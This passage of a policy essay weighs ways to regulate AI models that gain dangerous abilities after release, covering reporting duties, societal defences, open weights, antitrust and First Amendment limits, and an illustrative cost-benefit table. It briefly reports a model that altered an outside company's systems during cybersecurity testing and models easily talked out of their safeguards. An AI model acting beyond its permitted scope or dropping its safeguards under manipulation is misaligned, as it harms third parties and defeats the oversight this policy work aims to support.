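The regulator wouldn't need to decide what counts as a new model either. It could require large developers to report regularly on dangerous abilities they had discovered in any model they were training, storing or deploying. If Company A were large enough, this duty could apply to Model M years after release, as long as A still had a copy.

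A spending threshold of $1 billion a year would miss small companies that modify models. The computing for M cost about $56 million, so Company A could train it and stay far below the threshold. Company B's fine-tuning cost about $10.5 million. Courts can treat affiliated firms as one when a company splits its spending among subsidiaries, but A, B and C are independent. A hybrid like the FRONTIER Act's tiers wouldn't cover B either, because companies must still meet a compute test to be covered.

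Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their approach may be inadequate if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, and that they "do not have any very good answer" for regulating those models. Strict limits on possessing powerful models might threaten personal liberty and would probably fail without international cooperation. In a note, they cautiously suggest covering any developer whose model clearly shows a highly dangerous ability. That could include B, but only after someone had tested B's version, and B would have a reason not to test it.

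In July 2025 they could treat this spread as a future possibility. GLM-5.3 suggests that it has since begun in cybersecurity.

### Strengthen society's defences

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) proposes reducing the harm that a capability does once it has spread. Its measures help people avoid a harmful use, defend against it or remedy the damage. For an attack with an engineered virus, a DNA supplier can refuse a suspicious order, hospitals can detect the outbreak early and stock protective equipment, and doctors can treat the sick. These defences work whether or not anyone knows which model the attacker used. Anderljung, who led the 2023 white paper on frontier AI, co-wrote the paper, which presents adaptation as a complement to rules on models.

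Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They reject "nonproliferation", policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, such as licences to build models or bans on open weights. A leak or a cheaper training method can defeat such a policy all at once. They would rather fund many separate defences close to where attacks happen. The measures they criticise include curbs on fine-tuning by downstream developers, so they would probably dislike much of what regulators might ask of Company B.

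Their best evidence comes from computer security. Their later Knight First Amendment Institute essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, describes automated tools that have long found software flaws on a scale no person could match. Anyone could download these tools, yet they came to be used mainly for defence, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems. The hacker in Unit 42's case relied on published flaws, so organisations that had patched them were safe from those attacks.

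Helen Toner points out in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that training the best model keeps getting more expensive, while matching a fixed level of ability gets cheaper. A rule aimed at the frontier can therefore follow the few companies there for years, but a rule against a particular ability has to cover more and more people. Toner calls the time between when a frontier model gains an ability and when that ability becomes widely available an "adaptation buffer". Society can use this time to patch systems, screen DNA orders and develop vaccines, and a short delay in open release extends it.

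Changes after release can remove the buffer. Suppose a frontier model gains the ability to attack power stations, and open models usually catch up six months later. Grid operators then have six months to prepare. But if somebody invents a scaffold that gives that ability to models people have already downloaded, the operators have no time to prepare. Toner acknowledges that a new technique might suddenly make released models much better at hacking. In that case, general defences such as faster patching are more useful than a plan for one expected threat.

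Regulators also can't rely on defences that don't exist yet. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that schools, hospitals and power grids often lack the capacity to defend themselves, and that American policy on resilience has been underwhelming. They blame the government's difficulty in passing laws, allocating money and coordinating its agencies. A government with those problems might also struggle to run a good licensing system, but defences it hasn't built don't justify leaving models uncovered.

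### Protect open release

In July 2026, Nvidia published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter warning against "premature restrictions" on open models. By then, 77 companies, foundations and research groups had signed it, according to Fierce Network's *China races ahead in open AI*. The signatories argue that open weights let customers choose a model that suits the job and avoid depending on one supplier. They also argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that many teams can search an open model for flaws. The letter concedes that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse.

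A country that restricts its own developers may also gain little safety. The Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* argues that foreign open models will remain available whatever the United States does. It adds that a lack of laboratory skill, materials and equipment does more to prevent biological attacks than a lack of access to text. This is a strong argument against an American ban but a weaker one against testing, which could at least warn suppliers and hospitals what to expect.

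Commercial interests affect both sides. Nvidia sells chips to companies that run open models, while closed developers benefit if open competitors face more rules. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that critics, including the presidential adviser David Sacks, fear such rules would entrench the largest companies. It also reports the opposing view of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who stresses that developers lose control of released weights. Masnick's *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google signed Nvidia's letter within days, but Anthropic did not.

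The benefits of openness justify allowing release but not skipping the tests. Tech Policy Press's *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* gives the example of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that altered an outside company's systems during cybersecurity testing. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, and the article argues that this is no reason to test that version less rigorously.

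### Trade antitrust protection for open weights

In *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, published by the Manhattan Institute in October 2026, Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer propose giving leading American developers the safe harbour (legal protection) from antitrust law that they want so they can cooperate on security threats. In return, the companies would have to publish the weights of capable models on a predictable schedule, once the models had passed independent risk evaluations. Gupta, Fuller and Speer want to give developers an American alternative to Chinese open models. They cite tests in which the Chinese models were far easier to hijack or talk out of their safeguards.

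The need for antitrust protection is plausible. An August 2026 article in Just Security reports that company lawyers hesitate to let researchers contact rival firms about security problems because the law is unclear. But Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an exemption a ruse, and the Trump administration has called it "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The exemption Law360 describes is broad and would let companies slow development together. An exemption limited to sharing information about attacks would give them much less room to suppress competition.

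The evaluation before release is the weak point for models that become dangerous later, because such a model can pass one, as Model M did. A promised release date would also pressure the evaluators to finish on time and pass the model, but a public schedule would tell hospitals and software companies when a capable model was coming. The bargain would be safer if the evaluation included worst-case testing, and if a failed test cancelled the release but the developer kept its antitrust protection.

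### Are model weights protected speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits laws that restrict speech. In the 1990s, a federal appeals panel held that the source code of an encryption program called Snuffle was expressive enough to be protected. The court later withdrew that opinion, and the government settled. The opinion therefore has no legal force, but as Lawfare explains, other courts have often cited it. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code.

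Another Lawfare article makes the bolder argument that language models are models of expressive activity, and so have a good claim to count as "pure speech". A restriction on them would then face strict scrutiny, which means the government would have to show a compelling purpose and choose the least restrictive way to achieve it.

Weights are harder to defend as speech than source code, because a programmer can learn an idea by reading code but nobody can read billions of weights that way. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the First Amendment likely protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) argues that a chatbot's answers are not the speech of its developer or its user, though rules on tools that help people speak still face a milder First Amendment test. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment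 Problem* calls the First Amendment case against California's SB 1047 quite weak, though its writers disagreed about whether the bill was good policy.

The danger for regulators is a licence. Mark and Scher classify limits on open release as an administrative prior restraint, which means that a person needs an official's permission before speaking. Courts are especially suspicious of these. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but recommends building the protections into any licensing system anyway. The Supreme Court set out the strictest version in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship. A cautious licensing rule for weights would follow it:

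1. The rule sets a clear standard, such as a danger level on a published test, so that officials cannot refuse a model because they dislike its answers.
2. The agency decides by a short, fixed deadline.
3. If the agency wants to refuse, it must promptly go to court and prove its case.
4. The court rules quickly.

A court might require less if the rule does not depend on what a model expresses. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court let a city require permits for large park events without having to start the court case itself, as long as the standards were clear and applicants could appeal.

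Some existing ideas would fit badly with these safeguards. A 90-day wait, as in chemicals law, may be too long. Neither a classified benchmark nor the unpublished federal review gives developers a clear standard. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) treats that review as a licensing system in practice.

Registration is less likely to violate the First Amendment, because Company A could publish M without anyone's approval. But a duty to disclose information can violate it too. Coleman (2026), in slides for Kentucky legislators, warns that courts often strike down disclosure rules that are subjective or overly burdensome. A duty to report M's training compute and test scores should be easier to defend than a duty to write an essay on its possible effects on society.

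### What covering 200 harmless models might cost

Suppose a broader definition would cover 200 harmless models and one dangerous model that the narrow definition misses. All of these figures are invented:

- Covering each harmless model costs $1.5 million in tests, paperwork and delay, or $300 million in total.
- If the law misses the dangerous model, there is a 1% chance that someone uses it in an attack.
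- The attack would do $100 billion of harm: 5,000 deaths, valued at $10 million each, and $50 billion of damage.
- Covering the dangerous model removes a quarter of that risk. The tests may miss the danger, or the attacker may use something else.

Missing the model has an expected cost of $1 billion, based on a 1% chance of an attack that causes $100 billion in damage. Covering the model would avoid a quarter of that expected cost, or $250 million, but would cost $300 million. On these figures, the narrow definition is better, but a higher chance of attack could reverse the result.

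| Chance of an attack if the law misses the model | Expected harm avoided by covering it | Cheaper definition |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $25 million | Narrow |
| 1% | $250 million | Narrow, by a little |
| 1.2% | $300 million | Neither |
| 10% | $2.5 billion | Broad |

The chance of an attack decides the result because it is by far the least certain figure. If ten developers gave up on open release, and each of their models would have been worth $30 million to users, the cost of the broad definition would double, but the break-even chance would rise only from 1.2% to 2.4%. By contrast, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that estimates of AI risk often differ by factors of ten or more.

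They reject this kind of calculation altogether. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from records of millions of earlier crashes, but nobody has comparable records for AI catastrophes. They also doubt that anyone can put a price on restricting people's freedom. These are good reasons not to treat the 1% as a finding. The break-even figure is still useful, because people who disagree about the risk only need to decide whether the risk is above or below 1.2%.

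Timing can matter as much as the chance of an attack. If the law covers the model only after people have downloaded it, coverage might remove 1% of the risk instead of 25%. The chance of an attack would then have to be 30% to justify the same cost.

A cheaper first test would also help. Suppose every harmless model first goes through a $20,000 test, and only one in ten needs the full $1.5 million process. The total falls to $34 million and the break-even chance to about 0.14%, provided that the cheap test doesn't miss the dangerous model. The $266 million saved could pay for DNA screening and software patches, which would still help if the test missed that model.
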